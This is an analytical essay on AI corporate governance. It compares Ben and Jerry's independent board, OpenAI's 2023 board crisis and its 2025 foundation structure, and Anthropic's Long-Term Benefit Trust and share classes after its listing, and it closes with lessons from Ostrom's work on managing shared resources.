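OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose charters name a benefit to the public. Under Delaware law, their directors must balance that benefit against the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of other people the company affects. The law doesn't specify how much weight each should get, so directors may give profit a fifth of the weight or nearly all of it.

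Hardly anyone can challenge the balance the directors choose. If they are informed and have no personal conflict of interest, a court will accept their decision unless no person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve it. They owe no duty to the public that is supposed to benefit. Only shareholders can sue, and in an unlisted company they need at least 2% of the shares. In a company worth $500 billion, that is a $10 billion stake, and shareholders with that much invested are unlikely to sue directors for putting profit first. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* adds that courts seldom second-guess the directors of ordinary companies either, so the special form may change little.

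The form therefore allows directors to keep a costly safety commitment but gives them no particular reason to. Providing that reason is the job of a mission guardian, a person or body outside the investors' control that may put the company's mission before profit. Guardians usually choose their own successors, which protects them from investors but can also mean that nobody can dismiss them for doing the job badly. Fried and Reiter call them "agents without principals".

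### Ice cream in Israel

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben and Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and made it known for progressive politics. By 1999 its shares had lost nearly half their peak value, and in 2000 the consumer-goods group Unilever bought it. To get the deal, Unilever agreed to an independent 11-seat board. Unilever filled two of the seats, one with the chief executive. The other nine directors elected their own successors, and only those nine could remove any of them.

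Unilever kept control of finance and operations, and it controlled the staff through the chief executive. The board had "primary responsibility" for the company's historical social mission and the brand's integrity. It could block any use of the trademark that it reasonably thought would damage that integrity.

For two decades the independent directors and Unilever kept their quarrels private. The directors sometimes considered suing, but they also seem to have got results. By their own account, they objected in 2008 to a plan to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, and Unilever kept it open.

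The peace ended over Israel, where Avi Zinger had made and sold the ice cream under licence since the late 1980s. The board, led by Anuradha Mittal, decided that sales in the parts of his territory beyond Israel's 1967 borders were inconsistent with the company's values. Israeli law barred Zinger from refusing to serve those places while selling in Israel, so he kept selling in both. In July 2021 Ben and Jerry's announced that it would not renew his licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive also promised to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement", but the board publicly disowned that promise.

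At least half a dozen American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and Zinger sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled with him by giving him the rights to the business in Israel and the territories, along with the brand's Hebrew and Arabic names. His licence had about six months left, but now he could sell the ice cream there indefinitely.

The independent directors sued Unilever, settled, and sued again in 2024. In December 2025 Unilever finished spinning off its ice-cream brands into the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum then changed Ben and Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, counting years already served. This removed Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the two company appointees. Early in 2026 the former directors asked a court to let them challenge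 the changes.

Fried and Reiter argue that the Israel decision went beyond the board's mandate. The governing documents listed 11 social priorities, mostly about sustainability, charity, cooperatives, and keeping growth hormones and genetically modified ingredients out of the product. The articles also described the mission as "nonpartisan". But they also mentioned eliminating injustice in "local, national and international communities", and the merger agreement allowed the company's objectives to evolve if they stayed consistent with its history. Each side could find support in the documents, as theologians could in the ban on usury, and nobody was responsible for deciding between them unless someone sued.

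### OpenAI's board from 2015 to 2023

Altman, Musk and others set up OpenAI in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit to develop AI "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its directors, like the independent ones at Ben and Jerry's, elected their own successors.

By 2019 OpenAI had concluded that donations would not pay for its research, so it moved its staff and work into a for-profit subsidiary that could take outside investment. Investors could earn up to a hundred times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI warned them to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft invested $1 billion and later raised its commitment to as much as $13 billion, on which the cap would have allowed it $1.3 trillion. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that OpenAI would have had to become one of the world's largest companies before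 the cap took effect.

OpenAI's board had much more formal power than the one at Ben and Jerry's, because it controlled the whole business. On 17 November 2023, four of its six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft learned of it only minutes beforehand. When OpenAI's chief strategy officer told the directors that their duties could not include letting the company die, one replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission".

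About 700 of the 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many stood to lose a lot of money, because outside investors had been about to buy shares from employees, and the Harvard chapter cites reports that some investors were pulling out and considering valuing the company's equity at zero. Within five days the board agreed to take Altman back. Of the directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

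The directors' motives are still in dispute. Journalists reported at the time that the directors feared Altman was commercialising the technology too fast, but an independent review later attributed his dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about safety (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*).

### The terms of October 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation in which the nonprofit would hold a "significant" stake but no longer have control. It dropped that plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. On 28 October 2025, after both had agreed not to object, it completed a different restructuring that removed the cap on profits. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. Microsoft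 owns 27%, and other investors and current and former employees own the remaining 47%.

The Foundation keeps control through a special class of shares. Under the memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025), the Foundation's board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. Other shareholders may also remove up to a third of the directors in any year with two-thirds of their votes, but the Foundation chooses the replacements. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or sell itself. The memorandum lets the Foundation's board decide whether to keep the special shares, but the board must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control.

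On safety and security issues, the company's charter also replaces the usual balancing with a stricter rule. Directors may consider only the mission, not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders" or anyone else's interests. They cannot be liable to shareholders for following this rule. The charter does not define the line between safety issues and ordinary business, but under the memorandum the rule covers everything the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee decides.

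According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even when the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. The committee belongs to the Foundation, and its chair may not be a director of the company. The current chair, Zico Kolter, may attend all the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

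It is less clear what happens if the committee does nothing. Under California's memorandum, the committee is to have an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety, which suggests that a release needs its consent. But that right must follow "current practice", and the contract that sets it out goes to the attorney general and need not be published. In practice, Stokel-Walker reports, an internal group assesses each model's risks, and Altman or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough to release. An inattentive committee would hold up releases if they need its signature, but would let them all through if it has to step in to stop them. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the contract.

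The California Attorney General also obtained a yearly public report on the company's progress towards its mission, regular meetings with Foundation directors and senior managers, and the right to hire experts at the Foundation's expense when reviewing major transactions. A San Francisco court hears any disputes. However, OpenAI and the attorney general can end the memorandum at any time by written agreement, without a judge's permission, which Franklin's trustees needed to change his terms. A future attorney general who liked OpenAI's plans could therefore release it from these commitments, though the Foundation's duties under charity law would remain.

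### The first year under the new terms

At first the company and the Foundation had the same directors, except for Kolter, who sat only on the Foundation's board. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* called the boards "virtually identical" and said the Foundation's directors largely defer to Altman. A board with this much overlap is mostly reviewing its own decisions when it reviews the company.

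The Delaware Department of Justice required a second Foundation-only director within a year. In September 2026, about a month before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at the U.S. government's centre for testing AI models. He joined the safety committee and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. His appointment meets Delaware's condition, but California asks for "at least one current" Foundation director besides the chair, which could mean someone already on the board in October 2025. If nobody else has changed seats, seven of the Foundation's nine directors still also sit on the company's board.

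Research on companies owned by foundations suggests this is a weakness. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* cites evidence that such companies resist commercial pressure better when the foundation's directors keep some distance from the managers. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the 2025 settlement protects the mission better than OpenAI's earlier proposals did. But she said of directors who serve on both boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

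The Foundation has its own reason to want those profits. Before the deal closed, OpenAI expected the Foundation's stake in the company to be worth more than $100 billion. The Hershey trust had a similar financial interest in Hershey, but unlike the Foundation, it never had to judge whether the company's products were too dangerous to sell.

There is no clear public record of the safety committee halting a release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the original restructuring, says the arrangement met its most significant test about nine months after the deal, but still writes that the committee "supposedly" has an approval right. The lack of recorded vetoes is weak evidence either way, since the committee may have won changes in private or simply approved whatever it saw.

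Musk, who now owns a competing AI company, sued OpenAI in 2024, claiming that it had betrayed its nonprofit mission by commercialising its technology with Microsoft. Former directors testified at the trial that Altman had misled them. Gioino (2026) reports in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that a federal jury ruled against Musk on 18 May 2026. The two attorneys general are now the only outsiders with clear authority to enforce the Foundation's mission.

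The attorneys general may soon have to decide whether to relax their terms. By June 2026 investors expected OpenAI to list its shares, though it had not done so by early December. Fried told Gioino that if the structure lowers the price OpenAI can get, he would not be surprised if the company asked them to modify the agreement. A listing would also help the mission modestly, because shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation need only $2 million of shares to sue over how its directors balance their duties. A charity or a concerned millionaire could then bring a case, though nearly any decision by the directors would pass the legal test.

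### Do guardians do too little or too much?

Most critics of guardian boards expect them to do too little. Soon after Altman's return, the law professor Roberto Tallarita wrote that "even creative governance structures will struggle to tame the profit motive", because AI companies need so much outside money. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* puts more blame on "superstakeholders" such as OpenAI's employees and Microsoft. Altman had said that without Microsoft's servers OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed".

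The chapter discusses two ways to change these incentives. A company could give employees more shares if it meets safety goals and fewer if it doesn't. It could also issue bonds that turn into shares if it abandons its mission, diluting the existing owners. Both have drawbacks, according to the chapter, because safety is hard to measure, employees will not wait decades for their pay, and few investors want such bonds. Its conclusion, like Tallarita's, is that governments should not leave the problem to companies.

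Fried and Reiter think guardians may also do too much. Guardians answer to nobody and gain nothing if the mission succeeds, so they may both hurt investors and defeat their own purpose, which the two call "double trouble". Ben and Jerry's directors tried to end sales in Israel, but their attempt made those sales permanent. OpenAI's directors tried to remove a chief executive they did not trust, but he stayed and most of them left. Prominent researchers with a reputation for caring about safety, including Sutskever, later left to start rival companies.

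This account fits Ben and Jerry's fairly well. Within a year of the announcement, the directors had the opposite of what they wanted. The harm to investors is harder to measure, because Unilever published disappointing results at about the time it lost almost $10 billion of market value over a short period in July 2021.

The OpenAI case is weaker. Its investors had a bad week, but the delayed share sale went ahead in February 2024 at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Damage to safety is plausible, since most of the people who spoke to Kahn about OpenAI's safety team said its shortage of computing power got worse after Sutskever stopped coming to work. But those researchers might have left anyway, and moving safety work to another company does not necessarily make the world less safe. If the directors acted because they could no longer believe what Altman told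 them, they were also defending their access to reliable information, which every guardian needs.

In both cases the guardians took a drastic step and someone stronger reversed it. Unilever controlled the ice-cream business, and OpenAI's employees could quit. The directors did too much partly because they did not realise how little power they had. The two criticisms are therefore closer than they first appear, though their remedies differ. Fried and Reiter prefer an investor override, which would let a large majority of shareholders remove the guardians, as at Anthropic. They expect guardians who fear dismissal to avoid fights they would lose, but such guardians might also avoid some fights that the mission requires.

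Two failures are a very small sample, as Fried and Reiter acknowledge. Fried also discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration related to one of the disputes in the paper. If we count Ben and Jerry's until 2021 and OpenAI and Anthropic until now, the three companies have had guardians for about 32 years in total, with two breakdowns. That gives a hazard rate of about 6% a year, but with so few events the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.8% to 23%. Even the low end of that range is above 0.45%, the maximum for a fifty-year commitment.

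Defenders can reply that guardians who never cost investors anything would be pointless, and that OpenAI had warned its investors in writing. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, said they wanted to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission, which "comes first". OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* calls the 2025 structure the industry's strongest form of mission-focused governance. Fried and Reiter accept that AI, unlike ice cream, could seriously threaten humanity, and they take no position on whether society is better off with OpenAI's guardians. But Toner and another former director, Tasha McCauley, drew on their own experience to argue in *The Economist* in 2024 that AI companies must not govern themselves.

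Both sets of critics expect much the same from OpenAI over the next few years. Fried and Reiter doubt that its current directors will remove the CEO, as the board did in 2023. Competitors have caught up, so holding back one company would achieve less, and engineers could take an abandoned project elsewhere. The directors also gain influence as the Foundation's wealth grows. Fried and Reiter worry more about future directors, whom nobody can predict, since Ben and Jerry's had twenty quiet years before 2021.

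The safety committee could reduce both dangers by using its authority regularly, before a crisis. If it had to approve each major release in writing and publish its reasons, staff and investors would get used to its decisions, and the committee would find out early whether the company obeys them.

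## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic lets an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, choose most of its directors. Early investors agreed to a first version of the trust in 2021, the year the company was founded, and the current version dates from 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, and unlike the OpenAI Foundation, the trust gains nothing when the company it oversees becomes more valuable.

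Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026. On 20 November it announced that it had closed the offering, selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each for about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). The trust now has to protect the mission of a company with public investors, most of whom presumably bought the shares to make money.

### A trust without beneficiaries

An ordinary private trust holds property for particular people, who can sue if the trustees neglect them. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries, and its trustees must use what they hold to further a stated purpose, which need not be charitable.

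Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who worked on the trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers, described its design in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trust's purpose mirrors Anthropic's own. Trustees must ensure that the company combines profit with developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, and that it considers the people its conduct affects. Like the directors of any public benefit corporation, they must balance these aims, but they are not required to put safety first.

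The trust has five seats. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Trustees may request any information reasonably appropriate to their purpose, though the company can withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' secrets. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it expected the trust to deal with extreme risks rather than intervene in ordinary business, for instance by making sure leaders had reason to evaluate future models carefully instead of racing to release them first.

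Enforcement is the weakest part of the design. According to Morley and his co-authors, the company can enforce the trust agreement, and so can groups of shareholders who have owned enough stock for long enough. These parties are the most likely to object if the trustees do too much. Someone who thought the trustees were doing too little would have no obvious way to sue. A charity's trustees, by contrast, at least answer to an attorney general.

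### Control after the share offering

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a version of its prospectus filed two days before the listing, describes five classes of shares:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
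| F | The seven founders, through a joint company | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes most directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The trust chooses four of the seven directors. The founders hold a single Class F share, which lets them fill the other three seats and decide most other shareholder votes. A majority of the founders must agree on how to vote the share (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). If they can't agree, its votes are divided in the same proportion as the Class A votes. Otherwise, public investors have very little say, as Anthropic warned in the prospectus.

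Anthropic also put about 5% of its stock, worth some $70 billion at the offering price, into a Public Benefit Fund for donations and perhaps for people harmed by AI. The fund is separate from the trust, so the trustees still have no stake in the share price.

The trust has not always used its power, and it gave up its board majority for five months by being slow to fill a seat. When *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) analysed the company's charter in early October, one of the trust's four seats had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The trust's three remaining directors were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis. The other three directors were the chief executive, Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president, and an investors' representative. The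 charter let the chief executive break ties, so Amodei would have decided any vote that split the board along those lines, though such a split may never have come close to happening.

Accounts differ on whether the trust can stop a decision directly. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can block important decisions. The 2023 accounts mention only a right to advance notice of certain actions, and loops found the same in the charter. For example, the company must notify the trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model, and the trustees can then try to stop the transfer through the directors they chose. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) notes that the prospectus gives trustees no authority over daily management or strategy.

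It is also unclear who decides whether to release a dangerous model. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell. But Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement that management defer to the board on such a decision. OpenAI's safety committee has stronger formal powers, since it can halt a release.

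The seven founders' control is temporary, because their special share disappears once the number of them in their joint company has stayed below three for 90 days. If each founder had a 5% chance of leaving in any year, independently of the others, the share would have about an even chance of lasting twenty years and a 1% chance of lasting fifty. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust will matter most in the decades after the founders leave.

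Anthropic has planned for that period. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report from October, explains that the board will then divide into three groups serving overlapping three-year terms. A hostile investor would need several elections to replace all the directors elected by shareholders. Even if the trust's share passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, the charter would require directors to follow its provisions on public benefit. That is a weak safeguard by itself, because the law gives directors wide freedom to balance public benefit against profit.

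### Who could end the trust

The 2023 design allowed three ways to change the trust. The trustees and shareholders could agree on a change. The trustees and directors could also agree on one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board. This limit prevented trustees from choosing friendly directors and rewriting the rules with them. Finally, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent.

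This last route is the investor override, which Anthropic calls a "failsafe" and included because it thought it was unlikely to get such a new structure right at the first attempt. Anthropic made the required majority rise as the trust gained power, because by then there would be more experience and more at stake. This makes sense, because shareholders will be most tempted to remove the trustees when a model is both very dangerous and very profitable, and the override should be hardest to use then.

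Neither 2023 account gives the size of the majority. The figure circulating in 2026 was 85%, but that means little unless the reader knows whose votes count.

The founders' power to keep or end the trust depends on which shares count toward the 85% majority needed to end it. If the count includes the founders' special share, which carries 50.1% of the vote, nobody could end the trust against their wishes, and they would need about 70% of the Class A votes to end it themselves. If only ordinary shares count, the founders would need 15% to block the majority. They own about 240 million shares each, by Lichtenberg's figures, or roughly a tenth of the company in total. They might reach 15% if the count left out the non-voting shares of partners like Amazon, but otherwise outside investors could abolish the trust over their objections. If the rules exclude the founders altogether, as they might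 to stop insiders from escaping their own promise, only the other shareholders would decide.

The charter that loops examined did not settle this. It let the trust's share become an ordinary share only if the trustees and large majorities of several classes of shareholders consented, so loops inferred that the override must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. A voting agreement that the trust appears to have joined, and which might limit its choice of directors, was also unpublished. loops thought Anthropic might release both documents with the share offering and argued that the public had a right to see them. The case for publication is strong, since outsiders cannot rely on the trust if they don't know who can override it.

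The listing seems to have changed the balance of power. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. On that reading, the founders' votes do count, and the arrangement that the 85% figure describes may no longer be the most important one. Employees vote only on limited matters, which reportedly include some of the trust's nominees for director. If a nominee is refused, the employees decide.

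Giving employees a formal vote looks like an orderly version of the 2023 staff revolt at OpenAI. It could make the trust more legitimate and might reveal a conflict before it becomes a crisis. But many employees own shares and would lose money if a director stopped a profitable model.

### The promise to pause

The best test of the trust so far is what happened to Anthropic's best-known safety commitment. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 defined levels of danger for AI models and the safeguards each level required. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* quotes the policy's original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of more powerful models if the company's progress outran the necessary safeguards.

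Anthropic's board could loosen the policy whenever it chose, provided that it consulted the trust. People nevertheless compared the policy to Ulysses having his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without steering towards them. One longtime critic says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast". The comparison is flawed because Ulysses had ordered his crew to ignore him if he begged to be untied, whereas the board did not need the trust's consent to loosen the policy.

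The board had already made the promise more flexible in 2024. That version said the company might lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same level of danger without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then add little to the total risk.

In February 2026 the third version of the policy dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. It separates what Anthropic will do alone from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do, and moves many of the strictest safeguards into the second category. The company promised regular public reports on the risks of its models and a roadmap of safety goals, which it said were not hard commitments. Time reported that Anthropic would still consider delaying development, but only if its leaders thought both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

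Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan told Time that it would not help anyone if the company stopped training while competitors continued. The company also said that tests were less conclusive than it had hoped, so it was often hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. It added that governments had not adopted similar rules, and that a single company might be unable to provide some of the strongest safeguards without their help.

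These arguments are serious, because if a careful developer pauses and less careful ones do not, the pause may only change who builds the dangerous system. Critics reply that the promise was supposed to hold despite competition. Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had rivals, and it could have promised from the start to pause only if they did. It would have received less credit for that promise, which makes this a fairly clear case of time inconsistency. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, welcomed the new reports but told Time he was worried that without clear thresholds, danger might grow gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

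The promise had lasted two years and five months. Including the three AI commitments at the start of this history, four have now ended in about eleven years, which is still a hazard rate of about a third a year.

In the same week, however, Anthropic kept another promise despite serious consequences. Amodei refused a Pentagon demand to drop limits on using the company's models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A company that cared only about money would probably have given in. But management made the decision, so the episode is evidence about the present leaders and very little evidence about the trust.

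The public record of the trust's part in the February change is thin. The policy required the board to consult it. Trustees had chosen three of the six directors then in office, and Narasimhan, who gave them a majority, did not join until April. There is no public record of what the trustees advised or of any objection from them. They may have agreed with the change, or argued against it and lost, and outsiders cannot tell which. (According to thesythesis.ai, in *The Filing*, the trust can request outside review of Anthropic's risk reports. If so, it has a modest role under the new policy, and could use it to show some independence.)

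### Choosing directors and enforcing a promise

Even a determined trust with a board majority would have had trouble saving the pause commitment, because choosing directors is different from enforcing a particular promise.

If the trustees had wanted to keep the policy, they would first have had to learn of the plan to change it and persuade the directors they had appointed to vote against it. If those directors refused, the trustees could have removed them, found replacements willing to fight management, and waited for the new board to restore the policy. The chief executive would still have had to carry it out, and enough of the staff would have had to stay. This could easily take longer than a training run.

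The directors would not have breached any duty to the trust by voting for the change, either. A director might honestly decide that the old promise no longer served the mission, and the trustees might agree. Choosing directors protects a company's general character, which is useful when nobody can predict what decisions the company will face, but it gives outsiders no firm reason to expect any particular commitment to survive.

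A narrower power would better protect particular commitments. Anthropic could publish a list of its most important ones and amend its charter so that the board needed the trustees' written consent to weaken any of them. The trustees could then protect a commitment by withholding consent, without having to run the company or dismiss anyone, and they would be on record if they agreed to weaken it. The main drawback is that this rule could delay an urgently needed change, so the list should be short and state the purpose of each commitment.

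### A workable check or a powerless one

Morley and colleagues call the trust "a kind of modest experiment". They say the founders believe Anthropic can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and business, so the structure has to attract investors as well as restrain them. The override is essential to attracting investors, since few would put billions of dollars into a company whose guardians they could never remove.

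Fried and Reiter favour the override for a different reason: trustees who fear dismissal will avoid fights they would lose. But the override also makes the trustees weaker guardians, because it could affect every hard decision even if nobody ever uses it.

They assumed that investors would hold the override. If founders and employees now hold it in practice, it does less to reassure shareholders, but it should also be less of a threat to the mission, at least while the founders stay. Before the listing, Gioino's headline described "a safety mission Wall Street can veto". The founders' share makes that less true for now, but it may become true later, depending on what rules replace that share.

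The trust can choose and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors, and through them it could replace the chief executive of a trillion-dollar company, as OpenAI's board briefly did. Other critics therefore go too far when they call the trust powerless because its terms are secret and it is not known to have ever overruled management. Mowshowitz argues more carefully that the trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. Its trustees may pick honest and capable directors who run Anthropic well by ordinary standards but still take risks that a safety specialist would refuse.

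On 18 November 2026, the day before the listing, a statement organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, it accused the company of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the decision to drop the pause commitment. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. By 24 November the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a bitter split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it.

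Anthropic's filing gives some support to the charge about self-improving AI. In Mowshowitz's reading, the core of the company's business plan is to build AI that speeds up AI research, and the company warns that it will lose to rivals if it fails. He also finds that Anthropic will accept some outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

Amodei defended the company in general terms at the Nasdaq ceremony the next day. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) quotes him as saying that "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of Anthropic from the start. The company had given a more substantial answer in February, when it argued that restraint by one developer achieves little. The signed statement does not refute that argument. Its signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI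 to advance faster, and they probably disagree about what Anthropic should do instead. A company can also be unsafe and still be safer than its competitors. But when so many people who once trusted a company's promise stop believing the company, its next promise will be less credible, whatever its reasons for breaking the first.

### Nine trustees in three years

The first five trustees, in 2023, were Paul Christiano, founder of an AI alignment research centre; Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute; Kanika Bahl and Neil Buddy Shah, who each ran a global health or poverty charity; and Zach Robinson, who ran an organisation central to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Only Shah, who chairs the trust, remains. Christiano left in 2024 and is now on OpenAI's safety committee.

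The other trustees are now Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, who joined in the summer of 2026; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, who joined in October. None of the four made his career in AI safety research, though they may be better prepared in other ways. Bernanke has experienced political pressure on an independent institution, and Stubbs advises the government on technology. People with established careers elsewhere also need Anthropic's approval less. But they will depend more on others, often the company itself, to tell them what a model can do.

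The fifth seat became vacant in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge, left the trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, mentions the move without suggesting anything improper. Still, a trustee who hopes for a senior job at the company has a financial interest in pleasing it, even if he owns no shares in it. Barring trustees from working for Anthropic for several years after they leave would be a simple way to address this.

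At least nine people have served as trustees in a little over three years, and at least five have left, which is nearly a third of the seats each year. At that pace, the trust would replace its entire membership about sixteen times in fifty years. One-year terms make this turnover easy. They also make capture quicker, because any three trustees who agree could decline to re-elect the other two and choose their successors. Frazier called the selection of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", though the founders could at least meet the first five before choosing them.

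## What kept commitments alive and what ended them

Five trustees on one-year terms seem poorly suited to keeping a fifty-year promise, but none of the older stewards passes all six tests either. In the ratings below, A means the evidence is statistics on many cases, B means it is several documented cases, and C means it is one or two cases or a judgement about how the body works.

| Steward | Endurance | Fidelity | Resistance to capture | Power to act | Legitimacy | Ability to update |
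|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbeys and the Catholic Church | High (A): abbeys closed at 0.18% a year | Mixed (C): the usury ban kept its name and lost most of its force | Fair (B): monks elect abbots, but princes interfered | Low (C): no hold over AI companies | Mixed (C): strong among believers | Fair (C): doctrine moves slowly |
| Universities | High (B): dozens of medieval ones survive | Low (B): religious purposes faded | Mixed (B): tenure helps, grants hurt | Low (C): can study but not forbid | Fair (C): respected on facts, no mandate to rule | High (B): new staff and subjects |
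| Charitable trusts | High (C): Franklin's ran 200 years | High (B): judges defended donors' terms | Mixed (C): Hershey's trustees gave way | Mixed (B): depends on votes or money held | Mixed (C): a donor's wishes can become offensive | Low (B): needs a judge |
| Central banks and agencies | Mixed (B): old banks, recent independence | Fair (A): lower inflation in rich countries, cause disputed | Mixed (A): a tenth face pressure each year | High (B): set rates or issue orders | Fair (B): legal mandate, frequent attacks | High (B): revise policy routinely |
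| Constitutional courts | Mixed (A): half of constitutions end by age 18 | Mixed (B): meanings shift with the judges | Mixed (B): Germany's held, Hungary's did not | Fair (B): can void laws, cannot inspect | Fair (C): lasts while parties expect to lose power | Low (C): rulings can take years |
| Nuclear inspectors | Fair (A): 39% of intergovernmental bodies have ended | High (C): still report what they cannot verify | Fair (C): 35 governments share control | Low (B): Iran can keep them out | Fair (B): near-universal treaty, unequal bargain | Mixed (C): stronger inspections are optional |
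| OpenAI Foundation | Unknown (C): one year on present terms | Doubtful (C): the profit cap has gone | Low (C): shared directors, huge stake | High on paper (C): can halt a release | Doubtful (C): staff overruled the board in 2023 | High (C): few people need to agree |
| Anthropic's trust | Unknown (C): three years old | Unknown (C): its advice is secret | Mixed (C): no shares, fast turnover | Fair (C): picks four of seven directors | Disputed (C): critics doubt its independence | High (C): terms have changed already |

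Institutions that last a long time seldom have power over AI developers. Abbeys and universities have the best record of survival, but they have no power to stop a developer. The two bodies with direct authority over a developer are too new for us to know whether they will last. Central banks come closest to having both longevity and power, but the Supreme Court has probably made it impossible to create a body like the Federal Reserve for AI in the United States.

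The evidence is also stronger on whether institutions survived than on whether they kept their commitments, which is the more useful thing to know. Several of the A ratings concern endurance because researchers can count closures. Nobody has counted how many of their duties the surviving institutions kept, and the ratings for fidelity rest mostly on well-known disputes.

### Lessons from fisheries and forests

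Shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems allow a better comparison than famous cases do, because researchers have described many of them, including many that collapsed. In her chapter of Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom recalls looking for specific rules that the lasting systems had in common and finding none. She did find more general similarities, which she proposed in 1990 as eight design principles: clear boundaries, benefits in proportion to each user's contribution, a say for users in changing the rules, monitors who answer to the users, penalties that start small, cheap ways to settle disputes, a government that lets users organise, and, in large systems, several layers of organisation.

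*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) draws on 91 studies and 77 coded cases. Of the design principles, accountable monitoring had the strongest support. Where monitors were users or answerable to users, 27 of 28 communities managed the resource successfully, compared with 2 of 10 where they were neither. Having layers of organisation had the weakest support. Management succeeded in 27 of 40 cases with such layers and 4 of 11 without them.

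These figures deserve some caution because many case studies did not mention every principle, and their authors decided what counted as success. Success or failure can also affect which principles people adopt. Cox and colleagues cite a study of 95 Indian forests that found guards mostly in forests in poor condition, because villagers hired them after the forests had deteriorated. The reviewers are unsure whether principles from villages apply to larger systems.

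AI monitors should answer to the wider public that bears the risk, not to developers. Monitors of a fishery can answer to the fishermen they watch, because those fishermen are also the victims of a breach and go hungry when the fish run out. An AI developer takes most of the gain from a dangerous model and bears little of the harm, so an inspector who answered to developers would be captured.

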